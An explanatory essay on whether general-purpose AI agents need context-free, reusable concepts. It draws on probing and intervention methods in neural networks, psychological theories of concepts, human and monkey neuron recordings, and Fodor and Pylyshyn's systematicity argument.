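# Whether general-purpose AI agents need context-free concepts that they can reuse across domains

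## The claim and the terms it uses

AI researchers disagree about what a machine must store to handle many kinds of task. Some hold that it needs concepts that stay the same across settings, so that it can reuse them anywhere, while others think that knowledge made separately for each task is enough. Philosophers and psychologists argued over a similar question about human thought long before neural networks existed, and AI researchers now borrow from them.

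Suppose an agent working in a kitchen learns that moving a closed jar also moves the olives in it. Later it has to tidy a computer, where moving a folder moves the files in it, and then answer questions about geography, where a new law in France also applies in each French town. In all three cases, much of what happens to the container also happens to its contents, and anything inside the contents is also inside the container. But the cases also differ, because glass keeps the olives in, a file can have a copy somewhere else, and a country never moves. Does the agent need one concept, INSIDE, for all three cases, or can it use a separate concept for each?

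### Agents, concepts and activations

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, minimally define an agent as a policy, which is a rule that maps states and rewards to actions, plus the apparatus that carries out the rule. A general-purpose agent performs acceptably on many tasks, including some that nobody prepared it for. A task is one kind of problem with its own measure of success, such as clearing the top shelf. A domain is a set of tasks that share objects and rules, such as cooking, file management or geography. Context is whatever else is present when the agent uses a concept, such as the task, the surrounding words, the scene or the goal.

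A concept is what an agent stores about a kind of thing, property or relation and uses to sort, predict and act. INSIDE, for example, is a concept of a relation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward, so a concept in it has to take numerical form. For each input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. An internal state is a representation if it carries information about something and later processing uses it. Most of the representations discussed here are patterns in activations. A representation is task-specific if only one task uses it, even though other tasks concern the same things.

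A network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter, round of training on examples from a narrower task. Activations change with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed once training stops. Any lasting information a network has about containment is therefore stored in its weights, and researchers observe its effects in the activations.

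### What a probe can and cannot establish

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network's activations with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study a network's intermediate layers. To probe for INSIDE, a researcher freezes the network's weights and feeds it sentences, half of which describe one thing inside another. The researcher records the activation **a** at one layer for each sentence, then fits a weighted sum, **w** · **a** + *b*, choosing **w** and *b* so that the result is positive for the "inside" sentences and negative for the rest. The researcher then tests the formula on new sentences. If it sorts them well above chance, the activations carry the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

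A probe may fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99%.

A probe's success is harder to interpret than its failure. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a network forms a representation from the claim that it uses that representation to produce its output. The literature often conflates the two, but a probe can show only the first. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help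 with the task. A small nonlinear probe fitted to these networks could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 82.2% for the simplest network, compared with 82.4% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with, since in a further comparison, starting from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy for the simplest network from about 84% to 60%.

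Finding out what information a network uses requires intervening on its internal state. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. They proposed a better test, the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one location inside it is thought to hold the sum of the first two. The test runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the value at that location with the value it had during a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the location holds the sum, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the location does serve as the running sum. The equivalent test for INSIDE would be to copy an activation pattern from the network's run on a sentence about a jar into its run on a sentence about a folder, and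 see whether its answers about the files change as they should.

### The claim as an argument

People who say that general agents need context-free concepts seldom set the reasoning out in steps. It goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose agent meets tasks on which nobody trained it.
2. It can manage them only by applying what it already knows.
3. It can apply what it knows to a new task only if that knowledge does not depend on the old one.
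4. So it needs context-free concepts that it can reuse in any domain.

Step 1 looks true by definition, but Barack and Jaegle would object to the notion of generality behind it. They hold that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context and is specific to particular tasks. In their example, a man with Alzheimer's disease is slow to reach a museum in Manhattan but gets there because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Another man with the same illness, in the woods without his phone, cannot get back to his car. On this view, what a general agent needs depends on where it will have to act.

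Step 2 does not account for an agent that learns the new task from scratch. The kitchen agent could move its first folder and see what happens to the files. This takes little effort with a folder, but experimenting with many other things takes far more effort or is dangerous, so the step is plausible for many tasks but not true of all.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. An agent whose knowledge is entirely about jars might still use it in a new task if it can find a correspondence, with the folder in place of the jar and the file in place of the olive. Its knowledge would then help with the new task despite depending on the old one. The conclusion is also stronger than step 3 supports, because knowledge that does not depend on one old task may still be far from context-free. Independence from context is a matter of degree. In the strongest form, the pattern that represents a concept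 is identical in every context. In the weakest, later processing can recover the concept from the pattern, so an argument that agents need this form does not show that they need a stronger one.

### Three meanings of "needs"

Taken as a matter of logic, the claim is that no possible agent could be general without such concepts. A single counterexample would refute that, however wasteful it was: say, an immense table listing the right action for every situation in a finite world. A mathematical result points the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers and purely linear units, where an input **x** produces the hidden activation **W₁x** and the output **W₂W₁x**. Choose any invertible matrix **Q**, replace **W₁** with **QW₁** and **W₂** with **W₂Q⁻¹**, and the two changes cancel:

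**W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x**

Every output stays the same while the hidden activations change. Braun and colleagues could even arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the outline of an elephant, with the network still solving its task. Correct behaviour in these networks therefore does not determine how the hidden activations are arranged. Because **Q** is invertible, though, the hidden layer keeps the same information, and a linear probe that works on it before the swap has an exact counterpart that works after it. The change in arrangement therefore does not show that the networks can do without that information.

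A more modest claim is that reusable concepts are necessary for any agent with limited data and memory, which includes any agent that someone could build. An agent with three separate concepts of containment needs three sets of examples and must store what it learns in three places, while for an agent with one concept, examples about olives also help it learn about files. Across thousands of relations and domains, the difference might determine what is feasible. The linear networks offer a partial parallel. When Braun and colleagues required the weights to be as small as possible, or required the network to withstand random disturbances to its weights, most of the freedom in how it could represent inputs disappeared, and the training data determined how similar any two inputs look in the hidden layer. Such constraints can determine the form of a representation when the task alone does not,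 but this result does not show whether other tasks could share that form.

The claim can also be empirical, meaning that capable systems turn out to have such concepts. Training might produce them even if nothing required them, or fail to produce them even if they would help. These meanings call for different evidence. The immense table refutes only the claim about logic, and a measurement on one language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) bears directly only on the empirical claim.

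### Voss and Jovanović's version

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, state the requirement more openly than most. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any cognitive task, especially a novel one, about as well as a human. They write that such a system must encode its knowledge conceptually, representing things, actions and generalizations by their measurable attributes, as "vectors with a schema". A vector is a list of numbers, and the schema specifies what each number stands for. A jar's vector might have entries for its volume, its weight and how tightly the lid fits. They say the vectors belong in a knowledge graph, a store of items joined by links, in which Rover connects to "dog" and "dog" to "animal".

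Under the same list of requirements, the system must interpret its input in the context of earlier input, existing knowledge and current goals. The stored concept therefore stays fixed, but what a given sentence means to the system can still vary with the occasion. The system must also work in real time and with limited resources, so the position is easiest to defend as a claim about limited data and memory. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) reach a similar design from a different starting point in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, where they propose a vocabulary of concepts that an agent reuses across images, video, 3D scenes and robotics.

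In August 2023, Voss and Jovanović tested their own system, AIGO. They gave it 419 simple statements, some of which revised earlier ones (Tina wants a dog and a cat, then only a cat), and asked 737 questions about them. AIGO scored 88.89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under 1%. Voss works for the company that makes AIGO, and he and Jovanović both set the test and marked the answers. The statements, questions and answers together may well have exceeded the 8,000 tokens, or pieces of words, that their version of GPT-4 could take in at a time. The test measured how well a system keeps track of facts it has just been given. As described, it did not require a system to carry a concept from one domain to another. Both rival models are now three years old and long superseded, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

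The paper's broader conclusion was that "Statistical AI", the family that includes language models, had no clear path to AGI. Voss and Jovanović objected that the vectors in language models are based on which words occur together, have the same length for every concept, and do not change while the model is in use. Voss repeats the paper's conclusion in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*. His *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* calls for one common representation of all the knowledge and skills a system acquires.

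### What success in 2026 leaves open

That forecast now looks wrong. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither man defined AGI. Astra was, however, tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal for itself. It scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both are high scores on the kind of task that step 1 of the argument refers to. The gap between them also gives some support to Barack and Jaegle, since the model was the same and only the software around it had changed.

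In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cautions that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even within mathematics, nobody yet knows what the proof reveals about concepts. It consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, mathematicians do not know whether it contains new ideas or recombines old ones. Recombining old ideas would be a kind of reuse in the written argument, but it would not show what happens inside the model.

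Voss and Jovanović claimed both that general intelligence requires stored concepts of a certain kind and that statistical training will not produce them. The successes of 2026 make it hard to keep both claims, but it is unclear which is wrong. Perhaps the models formed reusable concepts, in which case only the claim about training was wrong. Or perhaps they manage without such concepts, which would undermine the claim that general intelligence requires them.

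Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show why these cannot be told apart by performance alone. They compared two small networks that draw the same skull by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target, while the other learned the finished picture by conventional training. The evolved network came close to having a single component for each regularity in the image. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network fractured, because the information behind one concept was split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that ought to be independent affected one another.

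It is a hypothesis that large language models are fractured in this way, and two networks that draw the same picture are weak evidence for it. They do show that networks with very different internal structures can produce identical output. A model could answer every question about jars, folders and countries correctly using three unconnected mechanisms. It would differ from a model with one shared mechanism when it had to learn something new. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network with one module for the arithmetic in calculus and another for the arithmetic in physics. If it learned a faster method while doing calculus, it would get no faster at physics.

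## What it means for a concept to be free of context

To say whether a model has one concept of containment or three, we need a rule for when two internal states count as the same concept. Psychologists faced this problem in people long before it came up for neural networks, and they still disagree about it. Some think a person brings the same core knowledge to every thought about lemons, while others think no two thoughts about lemons use quite the same concept.

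### Knowledge that comes to mind by default

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Machery (2009) argues that concepts are a stable core of knowledge. He defines a concept of x as the information about x that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most or all higher thinking about x, such as sorting, reasoning and understanding sentences. Anything else the person knows about x is background knowledge, which they use only when the default information is not enough. Most people's concept of a dog probably includes barking but not the fact that the Soviet Union sent a dog into orbit.

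Machery defines a concept as knowledge that comes to mind by default, whatever the context, and that we use in many kinds of thinking. Knowledge of grammar lacks the second property because, according to Machery, only the processes that parse and produce sentences have access to it. For an agent, the first property corresponds to being "context-free" and the second to being "reusable", and an agent's knowledge could have either property without the other.

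Machery also allows one person to have several concepts of the same thing, and he gives two tests for telling them apart. Suppose someone knows that water is usually transparent and that it consists of H₂O molecules. The two facts belong to different concepts of water if bringing one to mind does not make the other easier to retrieve. They also belong to different concepts if they lead to opposite verdicts on whether a liquid is water and the person treats both verdicts as equally authoritative. By the first test, the kitchen agent has separate concepts of containment if using its knowledge of jars does not make its knowledge of folders easier to retrieve.

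Part of Machery's evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published in 1982. People read a sentence and then confirmed that something in it had a certain property. They were about as quick to confirm that skunks stink after reading that a skunk was under a willow as after reading about its smell. But they were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on after reading that it had been renovated than after reading that it creaked under a repairman. Barsalou called the skunk's smell context-independent information and the fact that a roof can be walked on context-dependent information. On this account, a single concept contains both kinds of information.

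Other experiments seem to count against any fixed default. In 1983 Roth and Shoben found that people judged cows and goats to be typical animals after a sentence about milking, but horses and mules after one about riding. By 1985 Barsalou himself was suggesting that people may construct a different concept on each occasion, and that long-term memory contains no unchanging concepts.

Machery replies that many of these experiments asked about different categories. Animals that people milk and animals that people ride are two categories, so different answers about them do not show that either concept varies. He also cites Barsalou's own figures, which are consistent with a largely stable core. When the same person rated how typical various items were on two occasions, the ratings correlated at about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 between different people. A correlation of 0.8 still leaves about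 a third of the variation in one set of ratings unexplained by the other, although some of that may be inconsistency in how people rate.

### Concepts built at each use

In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) took Barsalou's later suggestion much further. They proposed that the stability of concepts may be an illusion and that people construct every concept at the moment of use, so no idea is ever the same twice. The phrase "ad hoc" comes from Barsalou, who used it for categories people put together to serve a goal, such as ways to stay awake on a long drive. According to Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, Casasanto and Lupyan were applying the phrase to even the most familiar categories by 2015. They held that someone thinking about pets constructs a different concept of a bird from someone thinking about dietary restrictions.

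An experiment by Athanasopoulos and colleagues on the concept of duration fits this view. English speakers, who talk of long and short times, tended to overestimate how long a line had been growing if it reached a greater length. Greek speakers, who talk of time more as a quantity, tended to overestimate how long a container had been filling with liquid if it ended up fuller. After exposure to Greek-style metaphors, English speakers made the Greek speakers' error, so their concept of duration evidently changed quickly. But the result would be the same if brief training had altered a stored concept, so the experiment does not show that they had no stored concept.

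The psychologists Yee and Thompson-Schill (2016) argue in *Putting concepts into context* that a concept cannot be cleanly separated from its context. They imagine a chef who searches a basket for a lemon with a perfectly yellow peel, then carves the peel into a flower. Colour matters most while she searches, but how the lemon behaves in her hand matters more while she carves, so it is unclear whether she is thinking about the same thing both times.

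Their evidence comes from many experiments in which an irrelevant activity changed what came to mind. Reading "lemon" does not normally help people process "daffodil", but it can if an earlier task with unrelated words has drawn their attention to colour. Hand movements that conflict with how people handle everyday objects interfere more with naming pencils than with naming tigers, which suggests that the feel of holding a pencil is part of what people call up when they name one.

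Yee and Thompson-Schill concede that such effects may also fit a view on which concepts are fixed and context only selects which parts become active. They reject that view because a fixed concept does not easily accommodate learning. This is a weak reason to give up on context-free concepts, because a chef's concept of a lemon could change over twenty years and still, on any given day, be the same whether the chef is searching for a lemon or carving one. Machery's definition explicitly allows a concept's contents to change over time.

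### What memory holds and what an occasion calls up

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate two meanings of "concept". Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, distinguishes the concept a person stores from the concept the person calls up on an occasion. New information can accumulate in the stored concept because it is stable, and the person can adapt because the called-up concept depends on context. Machery also allows for this, describing a two-step procedure in which a person retrieves default knowledge and then tailors it to the situation. The chef could have one stored concept of a lemon and call up two versions of it.

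Networks have a similar division between fixed weights and changing activations. But a network with three unconnected mechanisms for containment in jars, folders and countries also has fixed weights, and so does one that has memorized every answer separately. Stable storage therefore doesn't distinguish an agent with one concept of containment from an agent with three. A better question is how the representations a network produces for one concept in different contexts relate to one another, because later processing works on those representations.

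### Four grades of independence

Let *z*(*c*, *k*) be the representation that an agent calls up for concept *c* in context *k*. In a network this could be the average activation at one layer over many sentences that use *c* in *k*. Let *a*(*c*) be a list of numbers that depends only on the concept and *b*(*k*) a list that depends only on the context. Different concepts have different lists *a*(*c*). The grades, from strongest to weakest, are:

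- Identical: *z*(*c*, *k*) = *z*(*c*). The context makes no difference.
- Additive: *z*(*c*, *k*) = *a*(*c*) + *b*(*k*). The context adds the same list to every concept, so replacing one concept with another makes the same difference in every context.
- Mappable: *z*(*c*, *k*) = *T*ₖ(*a*(*c*)). Here *T*ₖ is a linear map plus a shift, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old numbers plus a constant. It must be reversible, and it must also work for concepts that nobody used to fit it.
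- Recoverable: in each context, some readout can tell from *z*(*c*, *k*) which concept it represents, but each context may need a different readout.

The table gives an example with two numbers per representation and four concepts that apply to both jars and folders. The kitchen numbers stay the same throughout, and the other columns give possible numbers for the computer context at each grade.

| Concept | Kitchen | Computer, identical | Computer, additive | Computer, mappable | Computer, only recoverable |
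|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPTY | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| INSIDE | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| OPEN | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| NEW | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (7, 2) | (6, 3) | (8, 2) |

In the additive column, the computer context adds (4, 0) to every representation, so going from EMPTY to INSIDE changes the representation by (2, 0), as it does in the kitchen context.

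In the mappable column, the computer context swaps the two numbers and then adds 4 to the first. Going from EMPTY to INSIDE now changes the representation by (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), so the representation is no longer additive. But a researcher who works out the rule from EMPTY, INSIDE and OPEN can use it to correctly predict that NEW, which is (3, 2) in the kitchen, becomes (6, 3).

In the last column the same rule predicts (6, 3) for NEW, but the network has (8, 2). Each concept can still be told apart from the others. On the computer, INSIDE is the only concept whose second number exceeds 2.5. In the kitchen, no concept's second number exceeds 2.5, but the first number minus the second exceeds 1.5 only for INSIDE.

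Each grade implies the next. An identical representation is additive with *b*(*k*) equal to zero. An additive representation is mappable because adding *b*(*k*) shifts every concept in the same way, and subtracting it reverses the shift. A mappable representation is recoverable because reversing *T*ₖ gives back *a*(*c*), which differs for each concept. This last step requires *T*ₖ to be reversible, since a map that multiplied everything by zero would turn all concepts into the same list. The reverse implications do not hold, as the table shows.

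Without the condition about unused concepts, the mappable grade would be trivial. With two numbers per representation, a linear map plus a shift can send any three points that are not in a line to any other three points, so it would fit EMPTY, INSIDE and OPEN perfectly however the network had placed them. Only the fourth concept tests the rule. With *n* numbers, such a map can fit up to *n* + 1 concepts in the same way. Activations in language models have thousands of numbers, so a map between two tasks can fit the concepts for 1 to 100 perfectly even if the tasks represent them in unrelated ways.

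The grades differ in how much a later process must learn when the context changes. If representations are identical, a process that responds to INSIDE in the kitchen also responds to it on the computer without further learning. If they are additive, the process has to correct for one shift, and if they are mappable, it has to correct for one translation. It can learn either correction from a few concepts and then apply it to the rest. If representations are only recoverable, it may have to learn each concept again in each context. Writers who call concepts context-free rarely say which grade they mean. Even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whose argument about new combinations is the best known in this debate, required only that a word make approximately the same contribution to each sentence.

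### One person in two stories

Some of the most direct evidence on stable concepts comes from recordings of single neurons in people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes in some of these patients' brains to find where seizures begin, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record neurons while the patients do a task. Most of this work concerns the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain area that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories. Some neurons there fire in response to almost any picture of one particular person or place.

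In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether such neurons also ignore the story in which a person appears. Each session had two stories for each of two people or places. In one story, the patient meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and another story puts him in a quite different setting. Patients saw and heard all four stories, then retold them from memory, 10 to 15 times.

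Of 737 recorded units (mostly single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not separate), 33 responded more to one of the people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories, so 97% showed no effect of context. Rey and colleagues could examine 22 of them during recall, and none differed between stories. A test with so few repetitions could miss a small difference, so they also tested for equivalence, which requires positive evidence that two responses are about the same. At least 95% of the cases that had shown no difference passed.

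The researchers also tried to identify the story from the combined activity of all the neurons recorded in a session. While patients learned the stories, a decoder identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50% for each. During recall, the figures were 75% and 45%. Both stories had used the same photograph of the person, which could have made the responses during learning look alike. The recall results avoid this problem because patients didn't see the photograph during recall.

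In these recordings, the representation of a person comes close to the identical grade. The patients could retell the stories, so their brains must also have stored which story was which. Rey and colleagues suggest that one group of neurons represents the person and another the waterfall, and that a memory of the meeting activates both. They recorded about 35 units per session, so they may have missed the neurons that held the rest of the story.

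### Pictures, questions and combinations

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) used a context that changed the patients' task. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two pictures, perhaps a biscuit and a train, and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session had four pictures and 300 trials, so every picture appeared many times after every question. The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons across 49 sessions with 16 patients.

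For each neuron they asked whether its firing depended on the picture, on the question, or on particular combinations of the two. Statisticians call an effect of combinations an interaction, and it amounts to a failure of the additive grade. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second for the biscuit and 4 times for the train after "Older?", and 12 and 6 times after "Brighter?". The difference between the pictures is 6 after either question, so this neuron is additive. Suppose another neuron fires 12 times a second for the train after "Brighter?" and 4 times in every other case. The difference between train and biscuit is then 8 after one question and 0 after the other. For two concepts and two contexts, the interaction is the difference between the two differences:

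[*z*(*c*₁, *k*₁) − *z*(*c*₂, *k*₁)] − [*z*(*c*₁, *k*₂) − *z*(*c*₂, *k*₂)]

If *z*(*c*, *k*) = *a*(*c*) + *b*(*k*), every term cancels and the interaction is zero. Conversely, if the interaction is zero for all pairs of concepts and contexts, the representation is additive.

Bausch and colleagues found 735 neurons that responded to the picture, the question or an interaction between the two. Of these, 597 responded to the picture and 200 to the question, with some overlap, but only 50 showed an interaction. The other 685, or 93%, showed no sign of a departure from additivity. Of those, 511 responded only to the picture, 119 only to the question and 55 to both.

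The 50 are still too many to be an accident, since chance would produce about three at the strict threshold that Bausch and colleagues used. A strict threshold also hides weak interactions, so they compared average effect sizes over all 3,109 neurons with those in shuffled data. The average effect was 0.114 for the picture, 0.059 for the question and 0.036 for interactions, while shuffled data gave 0.034 in each case. The interaction effect was therefore real but very small.

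One neuron responded only to a hamburger, and more strongly when the question was "Last seen in real life?". This effect is not additive, because the question changed the neuron's response to the hamburger but not to other items. It could still be mappable, since a context that multiplies a neuron's responses by a constant is a simple linear map. A count of interactions does not distinguish this kind of neuron from one that responds only to a single combination of item and question.

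More of the neurons in this experiment depended on context than in Rey and colleagues' study. In the hippocampus, 21% of the neurons that responded to the picture also responded to the question, and 10% showed an interaction between the two. The tasks may explain the difference. Patients could recognize Jackie Chan in the same way in either story, whereas answering "Bigger?" and "Like better?" requires different facts about a biscuit. Context may affect a representation more when it changes what the person has to do with the thing, as it does for Yee and Thompson-Schill's chef.

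### Trying a readout in a new context

Counting neurons one at a time can mislead, because later processing draws on many neurons together. A population can be additive even if every neuron in it responds to both the concept and the context. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, therefore tested whole populations. Their cross-condition test fits a readout in some conditions and tests it in others. An ordinary probe is also tested on new examples, but they come from the same conditions as its training examples.

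Applying the kitchen readout for INSIDE to each column shows what the test can detect. The readout subtracts the second number from the first and counts any result above 1.5 as INSIDE. It works unchanged in the identical column. In the additive column, the results for EMPTY, INSIDE, OPEN and NEW are 4, 6, 3 and 5, so the readout labels all four as INSIDE. INSIDE still has the highest result, so raising the cutoff to 5.5 repairs the readout. In the mappable column, the results are 4, 2, 5 and 3. INSIDE now has the lowest result, so changing the cutoff can't repair the readout.

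For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues also calculated a parallelism score, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. It measures whether the change from one value to another points in the same direction in each condition. An additive representation gets the maximum score. Neither measure can rule out the mappable grade, which has to be tested separately by fitting a map to some concepts and trying it on the rest.

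Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action and the reward depended on which of two sets of rules applied, and the rules switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. After a switch surprised them on one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. Bernardi and colleagues call the current rule set the "context", but it is what they tried to identify with their readout, so it corresponds to the concept *c* here. The image and the reward correspond to *k*.

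In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, an ordinary readout identified the rule set about 90% of the time just after an image appeared. The cross-condition readout, which was fitted to some kinds of trial and tested on others, did no better than guessing. In the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area, an ordinary readout was also about 90% accurate in the moments before neurons there could respond to the image, but the cross-condition readout reached about 80%. The ordinary readout alone would not have distinguished the two cases. After the image appeared, the cross-condition readout did little better than guessing in the cingulate cortex too.

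On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in all three areas that Bernardi and colleagues recorded. Ordinary accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on average, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that the monkeys relied on the more general format, but the two results differ mainly because the estimates for ordinary accuracy were much less certain.

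Bausch and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their patients. A readout fitted to identify pictures shown after some questions was 99.5% accurate on pictures shown after other questions, as accurate as one fitted to all the questions. A readout for the question was 87% accurate when fitted to all the pictures and 76% accurate on pictures that were new to it, where guessing would give 20%. So the representation of the picture was nearly the same whatever the question, but the representation of the question depended somewhat on the picture. The score for pictures was nearly perfect partly because Bausch and colleagues used neurons that responded to pictures on average over all five questions, and the responses of such neurons are likely to carry over from one question to another.

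### Human brains and other agents

Other recordings from the same part of the brain suggest that the format can change. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) built on the work with monkeys and found that people formed representations of this general kind as they learned to infer. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026), people chased virtual prey with a joystick. Single neurons responded to mixtures of the player's position, the prey's position and the direction of gaze, yet the activity of the population as a whole was arranged in a way that allowed generalization. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared a spatial task with a memory task and found neurons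 that changed what they represented, so a neuron that responds the same way in two stories may still respond differently after a larger change of task.

All the patients in these two main studies had drug-resistant epilepsy, and their doctors chose where the electrodes went. The results come from one region and may not hold for the rest of the brain. Before each experiment, Bausch and colleagues showed patients about 100 pictures without asking a question about them and kept four that made neurons fire. This inflates the number of neurons that respond to pictures, and it may favour pictures that produce a response whatever the question. Rey and colleagues used people and places that their patients already knew well, so they could not tell whether neurons would respond in the same way to a new acquaintance.

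The contexts were also similar by the standards of a general-purpose agent. Jackie Chan has the same face at a waterfall as he does elsewhere, whereas an olive in a jar and a town in France look nothing alike and share only the relation of being inside something. A stable response to a person is therefore weak evidence that people represent INSIDE the same way across domains.

Even perfect evidence about people would not show that every general agent must work as they do. Rey and colleagues note that neurons in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys commonly change their responses with the surroundings or the task. They speculate that the human arrangement may underlie distinctively human thinking, which would make it one successful design. Bernardi and colleagues point out that even their monkeys could have made the same choices using a large enough table of possible trial sequences, without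 a general representation of the rule set.

They also trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary readout of the network's last hidden layer could learn any of these divisions almost perfectly, but only the two used in training passed the cross-condition test. The weakest grade was therefore enough for the other 33 if the readout had examples of all eight digits, but what it learned from some digits did not carry over to the rest.

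## The argument from thinking new combinations

People can usually think about new combinations of familiar things without being taught each one. Anyone who can think that the jar is in the box can also think that the box is in the jar, even if they have never seen it there. Many philosophers take this ability as evidence that thoughts consist of parts that people can reuse in other thoughts.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that someone who can think that John is happy must be able to think that John has any other property they can conceive of. So anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad. Evans considered this a condition for thinking at all and called it the generality constraint.

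Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, describe it as a mainstream view that genuine thought requires abstract concepts that combine with one another. Even if thought does require them, it doesn't follow that an agent needs them to act well. In the paper's simulation, an agent meets 27 objects that differ in mass, charge and size, and predicts the results of six experiments on them. It could do this with a table of the right answers for all 162 pairs of object and experiment, without any concept of mass. But when agents had to deal with something new, those that had identified the hidden variables did noticeably better.

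### Phrase books and idioms

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a neural network. Their argument relies on facts about people rather than on a definition of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two ways of knowing English. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry can be learned without the others. Native speakers are never like this, and one who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences goes with the ability to understand certain others. They hold that thought is systematic too, probably even in animals, since it would be odd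 to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. But understanding one sentence helps with another only so far as the shared words mean approximately the same in both, a requirement they call the principle of compositionality. Knowing the usual meanings of "kicked" and "bucket", for example, does not help anyone work out that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the principle to mental representations as well, and conclude that the parts of thoughts are largely independent of context.

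A concept can keep the same meaning across contexts even when its effects vary. A good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves a person refreshed. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, "good" means roughly "answers to the relevant interest" in both phrases, and the noun supplies the interest. INSIDE could work similarly. Shaking a jar affects the olive inside it in a way that moving a folder does not affect a file, but perhaps only because jars and folders differ.

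### Fifty million thoughts from 1,050 parts

Suppose a robot knows of 1,000 individuals and 50 relations that can hold between two of them, such as LOVES, HATES and INSIDE. Any individual can come first and any can come second, so there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 50, or 50 million, thoughts it might need. The robot would need 50 million representations to store each thought separately, but only 1,050 to build them from parts, along with a rule for combining two individuals with a relation.

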